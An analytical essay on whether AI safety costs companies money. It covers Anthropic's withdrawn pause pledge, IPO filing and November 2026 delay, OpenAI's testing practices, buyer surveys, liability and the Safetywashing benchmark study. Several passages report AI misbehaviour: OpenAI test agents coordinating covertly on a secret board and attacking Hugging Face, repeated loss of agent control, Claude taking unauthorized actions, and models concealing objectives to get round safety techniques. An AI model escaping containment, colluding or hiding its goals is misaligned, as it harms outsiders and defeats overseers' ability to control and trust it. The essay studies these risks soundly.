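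In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that safety has hurt Anthropic commercially, writing that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He also admits "a real tension" in his strategy, because a company at the front of the field has more influence over its rivals but also speeds everyone up.

### The promise to pause

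Anthropic has also withdrawn a commitment that might have cost it a great deal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

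In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said the reason was flexibility. Anthropic Lies' *Longitudinal review*, from an anonymous and openly hostile website, reports that Anthropic also said some parts of its earlier theory of how it would improve the industry had not worked. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, it bears all the losses from stopping, and the world may be hardly any safer.

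But that argument assumes a pause would be expensive. A company loses nothing by promising to pause under certain conditions until those conditions are close to being met. When Anthropic made the promise, its models were much weaker and investors valued it at around $4 billion. By the time it withdrew the promise, the company was worth hundreds of billions and had far more to lose. The withdrawal does not prove that Anthropic expected to have to pause, since a company may drop a rule it thinks is badly designed. But if its managers had thought an open-ended pause would pay for itself, they would have had much less need for flexibility.

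Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic has still paused some training since then, around the end of August, although it had previously said it would not need to if its safety guardrails were followed. So a company can pause without having promised to, and it can then choose pauses it can afford. A binding promise might force it to stop when that would hurt its business most, and for as long as the problem lasts.

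### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, five days after Amodei's reply to Calvin, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the United States, a company must describe the main risks to its business in this filing, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that the filing differs from Anthropic's earlier warnings about catastrophic risk because the company's managers were legally liable for what they wrote. For years, those earlier warnings had also helped to market Anthropic as the safety-conscious company.

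Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors on its first page that profit will not always come first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors would find it hard to overrule the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic may therefore be able to accept losses that shareholders elsewhere would refuse, so its choices are weak evidence of what an ordinary company would do.

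Anthropic acknowledges a conflict between speed and safety among its risks. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes its warning that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. The company is describing how competition could make it less safe. If it feels unable to wait for the safety work, its shareholders avoid a delay and the public bears more of the risk. That added risk would not appear in a company's financial results.

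Anthropic also warns in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reports. Customers might delay or decide against buying its products, or demand extra protection in their contracts. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. So the company has told investors, in a document it can be held legally liable for, that limits on how people may use its models could lose it business well beyond the government.

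Lawyers list almost anything that might go wrong as a risk factor, because a long list protects the company from lawsuits. Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic's managers think safety and sales can conflict, but they don't show how often that happens or how much money is involved.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing understates the conflict between safety and business. He writes that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also believes the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI,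 and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic emphasised its sacrifices to its critics one week and played them down to investors the next. Both accounts could be accurate, since Amodei was describing the past year and investors care mostly about the future. But each account was also what its audience wanted to hear. An investor who relied on Mowshowitz's reading would have been surprised five weeks later, when Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else.

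### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay could grow if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

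News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Ortutay describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that starts training late might make up some of the time, but one that holds back a finished model loses sales it could make now.

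Anthropic is giving up staff time and money as well as six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic must also keep paying for computing, because some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. It may be able to use the spare chips to serve existing customers, which would make the delay cost less than the size of those contracts suggests.

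Amodei wants every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay it thinks it can accept if other companies don't wait too.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. A delay that only cost money should have lowered the share price. The closing figures come from the Korean article *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), which also shows how much else was moving in the market that day.

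| Share or index | Change on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.86% |
| Cloudflare (internet security) | +11.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks (internet security) | +10.1% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | +7.4% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | +1.37% |
| Nasdaq index | +1.45% |

An advocate of the commercial version would say that investors value caution, and some people in the market reportedly thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. A serious accident could destroy a business like Anthropic's, so shareholders might gladly give up six weeks to make one less likely.

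정 also mentions bargain hunting, because the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. That probably explains only part of the rise. A 15.86% gain to $106.45 means the shares had closed at about $91.88 on the previous trading day, so they were already 11% above the offering price when Amodei made his announcement. The price was already unsettled, since the shares had climbed by at least that much within a week without any news of a delay.

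Investors may also have expected something worse than a six-week delay, such as an open-ended halt or a serious accident. Safety advocates had been criticising Anthropic heavily, and rumours about its work on encryption had circulated all weekend. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had discovered weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This would explain why security companies' shares jumped, and it may have persuaded investors that Anthropic's models were more capable than they had thought. If so, some of them were buying because of a capability, although the day's headlines were about safety.

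An economist would normally separate these explanations by estimating how a share moves with the market and attributing the rest of its movement to the news. The Nasdaq's rise accounts for only a percentage point or two of Anthropic's gain. But the method needs a long price history and a day with only one important piece of news, and Anthropic had neither. More than half of the day's gain also came after the market opened, when the delay was already public. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest a long essay, or they may have been reacting to something else.

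The stock offering is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit duties. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the brand, but told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, so the safety commitments did not deter buyers. But the price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, little more than half the $2 trillion it had reportedly hoped for. The safety commitments could have lowered the price, but so could the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, or the worst November for US technology shares since 2008.

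If investors did reward the delay, that would be good evidence for the commercial version in this case, but not for the no-cost version, because the company would still have lost the six weeks and moved the staff. The delay would also be useless as a costly signal, because Amodei could not credibly list a decision that made Anthropic $190 billion more valuable among his sacrifices.

### Delays and hurried releases at other companies

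OpenAI has delayed releases for safety work, but it has also hurried that work. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the time before its release in March 2023 on safety testing and further training. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, days before its planned release, to allow more safety tests. Mistakes in such a model are harder to correct because a company cannot recall it once people have copies. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later as GPT-OSS, and both versions came near the top of Li and colleagues' safety ranking. OpenAI might have released an equally safe model on time if it had started the tests earlier.

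GPT-4o had a more hurried release in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff were invited to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. The company said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

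That explanation could be true. OpenAI had sped up its work on InstructGPT by reusing data and code, which was not careless. But an outsider who knows only that testing took less time cannot tell whether the company has reduced the alignment tax or stopped doing some of the safety work. To tell, the outsider would need to know whether the shorter tests still catch the same problems.

Competition gives companies a reason to weaken their safeguards. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. A company that expected its safeguards to win customers would have less need for such a clause, because it would gain customers from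 a careless rival.

Google's experience gives more support to the commercial version of the claim. Google had built a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the general public, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. ChatGPT's success changed Google's priorities, and in February 2023 it announced a rival called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

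This one-day price also has more than one explanation. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been more worried that Google was falling behind than that its chatbot made mistakes. If so, they were punishing Google for having waited. Still, any customer could notice and dislike Bard's error, whereas most would never discover a missing safeguard against biological weapons.

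## Reliability and controllability as things customers pay for

A customer who gives up on a chatbot because it gets facts wrong wants something that safety researchers want too. Defenders of the enabler frame build their main argument on this overlap:

1. Users want AI systems that do what they ask.
2. Nobody can give important work to a system that behaves unpredictably.
3. The methods that make systems predictable are safety methods.
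4. So safety work increases what people can use AI for.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and OpenAI's customers bore it out when most of them preferred InstructGPT to raw models.

A simple calculation supports the second premise. Suppose an agent, an AI system that works through a task on its own, gets each step right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent will complete about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right will complete about 90% of them. The two agents would look almost the same in a test of single answers, but a company could trust only the second with its payroll. In this sense reliability is a capability. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them, but in practice people often do correct them. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time if automatic tests catch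 the failures, so it is too strong to say that nobody would use an unreliable agent.

The third premise is the most problematic. Even if every method that makes a system predictable counts as safety, other safety methods may not make AI more useful. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not help a model run a payroll.

Customers want a system that obeys them, but the public sometimes needs it to refuse. InstructGPT obeyed users even when they told it to be toxic, and Anthropic lost the US military as a customer because it would not give the military full control.

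### Making safety profitable

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston wants to end the conflict between safety and speed by making safety profitable. Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, now runs a fund that backs companies selling safety tools. One company proves where an AI computation is physically running, another writes insurance standards for AI agents, and a third defends small businesses against digital attacks.

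He argues that safety creates trust and that progress depends on trust. About five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without hesitation because decades of work have made flying safe. Cybersecurity is a $300 billion industry, and companies can do business online at scale because customers trust their systems.

Both examples support the precondition version. But other companies pay the $300 billion that security companies earn, so the example counts against the no-cost version, even though those companies may be right to pay. Ralston comes close to the no-cost version when he writes that the idea of safety slowing progress "exists only in the heads of a few hyperventilating accelerationists". His fund also profits if people believe him. Even if his start-ups do very well, that will not show that safety is profitable for the AI developers who buy from them.

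Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, and he acts as if he believes it. In September 2026 he appeared at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce, to discuss a joint product. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that his recent warnings about the pace of AI dominated the conversation. Amodei told the audience that the industry should invest more in safety and set standards for everyone. Few executives would say this at a product launch if they thought it would drive customers away.

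Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported from its 2024 survey that Anthropic's share of the business market had doubled from 12% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2024). The most common reason organisations gave for changing models was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). These figures are too close to show that safety mattered most, and the first combines safety with security, which for most companies means protecting their own data. According to the same passage, some companies left GPT-4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available.

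Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in the enterprise market by July 2025. It drew on a survey of 150 technical leaders and concluded that "performance dictates vendor choice". Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and had reason to credit the company's principles if the survey had supported that. Anthropic's reputation for safety may well have helped, but most of its customers probably came for the quality of its models.

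### What buyers say they want

Businesses say that unreliable AI holds them back. In Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, the main barriers were unreliable or invented output (43%), security and privacy (42%) and inaccuracy (40%), and 86% of executives cited one of the three. Fortune (2025) reported a Harvard Business Review survey in which security and privacy were the largest barrier to wider use of agents, at 31%. In an EY-commissioned survey of 500 American decision makers, respondents named a lack of regulation among the obstacles, according to CIO Dive. This is good evidence for the precondition version, since regulation is supposed to hold these people back.

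Buyers also put control near the top when they choose a product. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, asked companies what mattered most in such a platform (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Security and governance came first (34%), followed by ease of integration (30%) and reliability and performance (24%). Only 2% chose a quick return on their money.

Many of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they found. Sinequa, for example, sells software that helps AI systems find accurate company information. The consultancy PwC, which sells advice on managing change, concluded instead that the biggest barrier is people's mindset and readiness for change rather than the technology. But it also found that trust lags for high-stakes uses, which is where the second premise ought to apply.

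Buyers judge results by other standards. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a 2026 survey of 820 decision makers in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). This is compatible with the other surveys, since reliability and security may be conditions a product has to meet before the buyer compares anything else. If so, a developer loses sales by failing to meet these conditions but gains little by far exceeding them.

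Control is also expensive for the buyer. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, a report by the research firm Forrester, describes a "trust tax" on companies that use agents, because they must log every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester thinks this currently costs too much, and reports that even the Bank of New York, one of the most advanced users in a regulated industry, has yet to get the full value from its agents. The bank cannot simply drop the records, because its customers and auditors want them.

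### What buyers choose

Customers of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models complained in 2026 about the price, having to share data, and refusals of legitimate requests. At the start of September, the company released new versions to address these complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards would now intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often in some users' cybersecurity sessions.

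As with OpenAI's shorter tests, the percentages alone do not show whether the safeguards became more accurate or Anthropic accepted more risk to keep its customers.

Anthropic had required business customers to let it store data so that it could monitor how they used its models. Mowshowitz lists this requirement among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Anthropic then introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data. The original safeguard seems to have cost it sales, and engineering reduced that cost.

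Price limits what buyers will spend on safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes American companies as suffering "sticker shock" over AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A manager struggling to justify the bill will scrutinize any part of it that brings no visible benefit.

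Some customers turn to models with fewer restrictions. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that businesses keep exploring open-weight models, mostly Chinese, for high-stakes decisions. Anyone can download, change and run these models on their own computers. But the executives Nguyen met wanted assurances that AI would be reliable, secure, confidential and safe.

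The two findings may fit together, because Nguyen's executives mostly use "controllability" to mean control by their own companies. A bank that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data private and doesn't have to worry that a supplier will suddenly change the model, so choosing an open-weight model can be a way to get that control. But the bank can also remove the model's safeguards, and so can anyone else who downloads it.

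### What buyers can see

The reliability argument covers catastrophic risk only if the reliability that customers buy is the same thing as the safety that prevents catastrophe. Customers mostly pay for safety properties that they can observe and that they like.

| How buyers experience the property | Examples | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| They notice it and want it | Following instructions, making few errors, keeping customers' data secure | Buyers use the product more and will pay for it |
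| They notice it and dislike it | Refusing harmless requests, delaying work, storing customers' data | Buyers complain or go elsewhere |
| They cannot observe it | Having no hidden goals, having a very low chance of catastrophic behaviour | Little, until something goes wrong |

Customers may see only some of a safeguard's effects. With a filter against biological weapons, they see the refusals but not any attack it prevents, so their reactions will make the filter look worse than it is.

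Rare failures are hard to notice because each customer sees only a small share of the tasks a model performs. If a flaw causes serious harm once in ten million tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of encountering it, and almost every such company will truthfully report that the model is reliable. But if all customers together run a billion tasks a day, the flaw will cause serious harm about 100 times a day.

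Hidden goals are even harder to detect, because a system that conceals its aims will behave well while people are watching. It might score better on reliability than an honest but clumsy system. Even developers may be getting worse at detecting hidden goals. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

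Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that the tools that give customers control often protect against disasters too. The log that a bank keeps for its auditors might also record an agent trying to disable its monitoring. An off switch works whether the agent is confused or hostile. An agent that reliably obeys an instruction to stay inside a test environment is both a better product and a safer one. So customers who pay for control are probably also funding some protection against disasters.

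But this protection covers only the safety work that customers want. They have reason to pay for logs that explain ordinary mistakes, but much less reason to pay for research into whether an agent could falsify those logs. Independent inspection could help. Some shoppers pay more for an organic label because somebody checks whether the farmer used pesticides, which they cannot taste for themselves. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a body that would certify evaluators and enforce standards, which would give buyers something to compare. However, certification depends on the quality of the tests, and tests for hidden goals are still poor.

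### Harm to people outside the sale

Buyers might ignore a risk even if they could see it, because it may fall on somebody else. Economists call an effect on people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. A factory's smoke is the usual example.

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $10 million and prevents the loss of $12 million in sales. The company comes out $2 million ahead, so it will adopt the measure without anyone urging it to.

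Now suppose another measure also costs $10 million but protects only $3 million in sales, while preventing $200 million in expected harm to outsiders. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so this could be a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion in damage. The measure would leave the company $7 million worse off, so a company interested only in profit will reject it, although everyone taken together would be at least $190 million better off.

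The commercial version of the claim is true of only one of the two measures, the one that protects $12 million in sales. A representative who described only that measure to a parliamentary committee would be choosing the case where the committee doesn't need to act.

Developers disclose some of these dangers, but they do it for their shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover those risks.

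### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a failure of control at OpenAI harmed an uninvolved company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and began to organise. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

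*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a Chinese open-source model helped Hugging Face defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build better defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

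The agents did not do as they were told, so a defender of the reliability argument can cite this case as support. But the agents were experimental, and no customer's task went wrong. People who pay for ChatGPT would have noticed nothing if Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept quiet. The agents were also persistent and good at working together, qualities that customers look for in an agent.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while it trains and experiments. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The company also told the attorney general's office that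 it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

If the allegation about safeguards is right, OpenAI protected the models its customers use and neglected the ones they never see. Based on the table above, we would expect this from a company that follows its customers' wishes. Part of this has a less damning explanation, since a developer cannot find out what a model can do while a filter is blocking it. But removing the filter makes containment of the test more important.

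The complaint argues that AI can achieve its potential only if companies develop it safely, which is the precondition version of the claim. It also describes an externality in legal terms, arguing that businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

No court has ruled on any of this yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman who said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

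### Liability, insurance and reputation

Defenders reply that a company cannot ignore harm to outsiders for long, because that harm also hurts the company. An analyst at Morningstar says an AI failure can affect investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

Reputational pressure works fastest. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the announcement, AI executives were demanding to know how the attack had happened, and OpenAI promised them a technical report. OpenAI published the report in late August and let outside researchers spend six days on its premises. On 1 September it said it would at first limit its new Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and it warned other users that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. That same week, Anthropic was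 relaxing its own safeguards to please customers.

The attack may have pushed OpenAI towards that caution, although Astra had also reached the level of cyber ability that the company classes as critical. There is little sign that the attack drove customers away. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic, which has the reputation for safety, struggled against OpenAI and others in the same quarter. Model quality is the more likely reason for that struggle, and Kelly notes that Anthropic's and Meta's agents had also been involved in incidents. But if the attack had been a disaster for OpenAI's reputation, it should have had some visible effect.

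Some of the reputational damage also falls on companies that didn't cause it. In Sinequa's survey, 84% of business leaders had come across ordinary chatbots sold as "agents", 88% said that this had lowered their trust in AI in general, and 29% had found it harder to get a budget for genuine projects. Incidents also damage a company's reputation only if people learn of them, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet about those that nobody else has noticed.

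Liability does not depend on customers' opinions, and it need not be perfect to work. Take the measure that would leave a company $7 million worse off while preventing $200 million in expected harm. If *p* is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for, it will adopt the measure when

3 + 200*p* > 10

which means when *p* is more than 3.5%. Victims could lose most of their cases and the threat of being sued would still change the company's decision, provided its managers judge the risk correctly. Managers who think an accident is a hundred times less likely than it is will leave the measure out even if they expect to pay for everything.

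California is trying to create that kind of pressure with its lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's central claim is that the company is a public nuisance because its conduct puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the ones the state calls risky. The changes might matter more than the money, because nobody pays to use a testing environment and it will be hard to say which profits came from running one badly. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users.

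Better security may not satisfy a court or prevent another attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test, and that researchers expect better security controls alone to fail as agents become more capable. A company facing large damages might then spend more on alignment research as well, as those who say safety serves capabilities hope. It might also decide that some tests are too dangerous to run, and accept slower progress.

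Insurance could make a distant risk affect a company's costs every year, because insurers can charge careful companies lower premiums. Ralston's fund backs a company that writes standards for this purpose. Insurers are good at pricing losses that happen often, such as leaked data or botched orders, because they have past claims to study. They have no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one.

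For the largest harms, liability weakens too, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the $200 million in expected harm comes from a one-in-a-million chance of $200 trillion in damage, which is more than the world produces in a year. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 million. That loss and the $3 million in protected sales total $4 million, well short of the $10 million the measure costs. The expected harm to outsiders is the same as with the 1% chance of a $20 billion accident, for which the company could have paid in full.

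Ralston accepts this limit, but for different reasons. He writes that existential threats from misaligned systems and permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and he calls for public investment and international cooperation to deal with them.

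## When capability gains are presented as safety

A developer that counts reliability as safety can announce a safer model every time it trains a better one, even if no one at the company has worked on safety. Critics call this safety-washing, or presenting capability gains or ordinary business conduct as progress on safety. The word comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. Reusing towels does save water, but it also saves the hotel money on laundry and doesn't show that the hotel is otherwise environmentally responsible.

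Safety-washing takes two forms. Researchers and companies can label capability progress as safety progress, or a company can use safety talk and commitments as publicity.

The capability version of the enabler frame makes it easy to label capability gains as safety. Newer models usually make fewer mistakes than older ones, partly because developers train them with more computing power. If making fewer mistakes counts as safety, nearly every new model is safer, and a company can improve its safety record just by using more computing power. The company's announcements could all be true and still mislead a legislator who had asked what it was doing to keep its models from helping people make pathogens.

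### How much safety tests measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the variance was 1.
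2. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, using a technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between models, so the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones count for more.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall tendency either way.

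In symbols, if *B*₁ to *B*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then

capability score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that aim to measure the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety test result always means a safer model.

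| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
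| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. Many also rose with the amount of computing used to train the models, so a developer could probably have raised its scores just by spending more on training. On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They knew more that could help someone build a weapon, and they flattered users more.

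Tests that sound alike can give opposite results. Models' knowledge of ethics correlated with capability, but their ethical behavior in a game did not. Resistance to attack also varied by test. Its correlation with capability was 81.5% on ANLI, a set of tricky language puzzles, but negative on jailbreaks. The ANLI result supports the argument that more intelligent systems will be harder to trick, while the jailbreak result supports the reply that clever people are as easy to poison as anyone else. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the overlap between safety and capability instead of trying to settle it by argument.

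The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One popular measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence but is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10 because the formula also rewards accuracy. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, they found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

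Ren and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind presented results from the control half of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as a measure of safety. In the other half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the old man as the person who couldn't use an app is relying on a stereotype. In the control half, the text contains the answer, so the model only has to read it, and scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

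They do not think safety-washing always comes from a wish to deceive. Other researchers may assume work is safety research because a safety team published it, and applicants describe ordinary projects as safety work to win grants. Companies also do it for public relations, particularly when regulators are watching.

### What the correlations cannot settle

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, drew a practical proposal from these results. The title refers to an observation by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that general methods using more computing tend to overtake clever methods designed for particular problems. If larger models will fix a safety problem anyway, they argue, safety researchers should leave it to the people who build larger models and work on problems that scale does not fix, such as jailbreaks and sycophancy. There may also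 be little computing available for safety if AI starts to speed up its own development, and it would be a mistake to spend it on making models cleverer.

The commenter shash42 objected that the correlations describe the history of AI and may reveal little about the tests. More capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety and had done more safety work. That work could have raised the safety scores while more computing power separately raised the capability scores. By the same reasoning, if developers start removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the large negative correlations at the bottom of the table could become positive. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by choosing which models to include.

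adamk, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the correlations do not show that capability causes safety and might not hold for later models. He called them a starting point and suggested comparing only models made with similar methods.

The paper contains a partial answer to shash42. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which had not been through post-training. The correlation for avoiding falsehoods was still 69.7%, and for sycophancy it was −65.6%, almost the same as in chat models. Safety training can't explain those figures, although developers may have chosen training data more carefully for newer base models.

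Another objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. Suppose each new generation of models makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task, but people trust it with four times as many tasks. The total number of dangerous mistakes then doubles. adamk and colleagues acknowledge that many safety properties overlap with capability, and their ideal is a training method that makes as many of these properties as possible improve with capability. But if every developer adopted such a method, safety tests would correlate highly with capability and would look like tools for safety-washing. A high correlation could therefore be a sign that earlier safety work succeeded.

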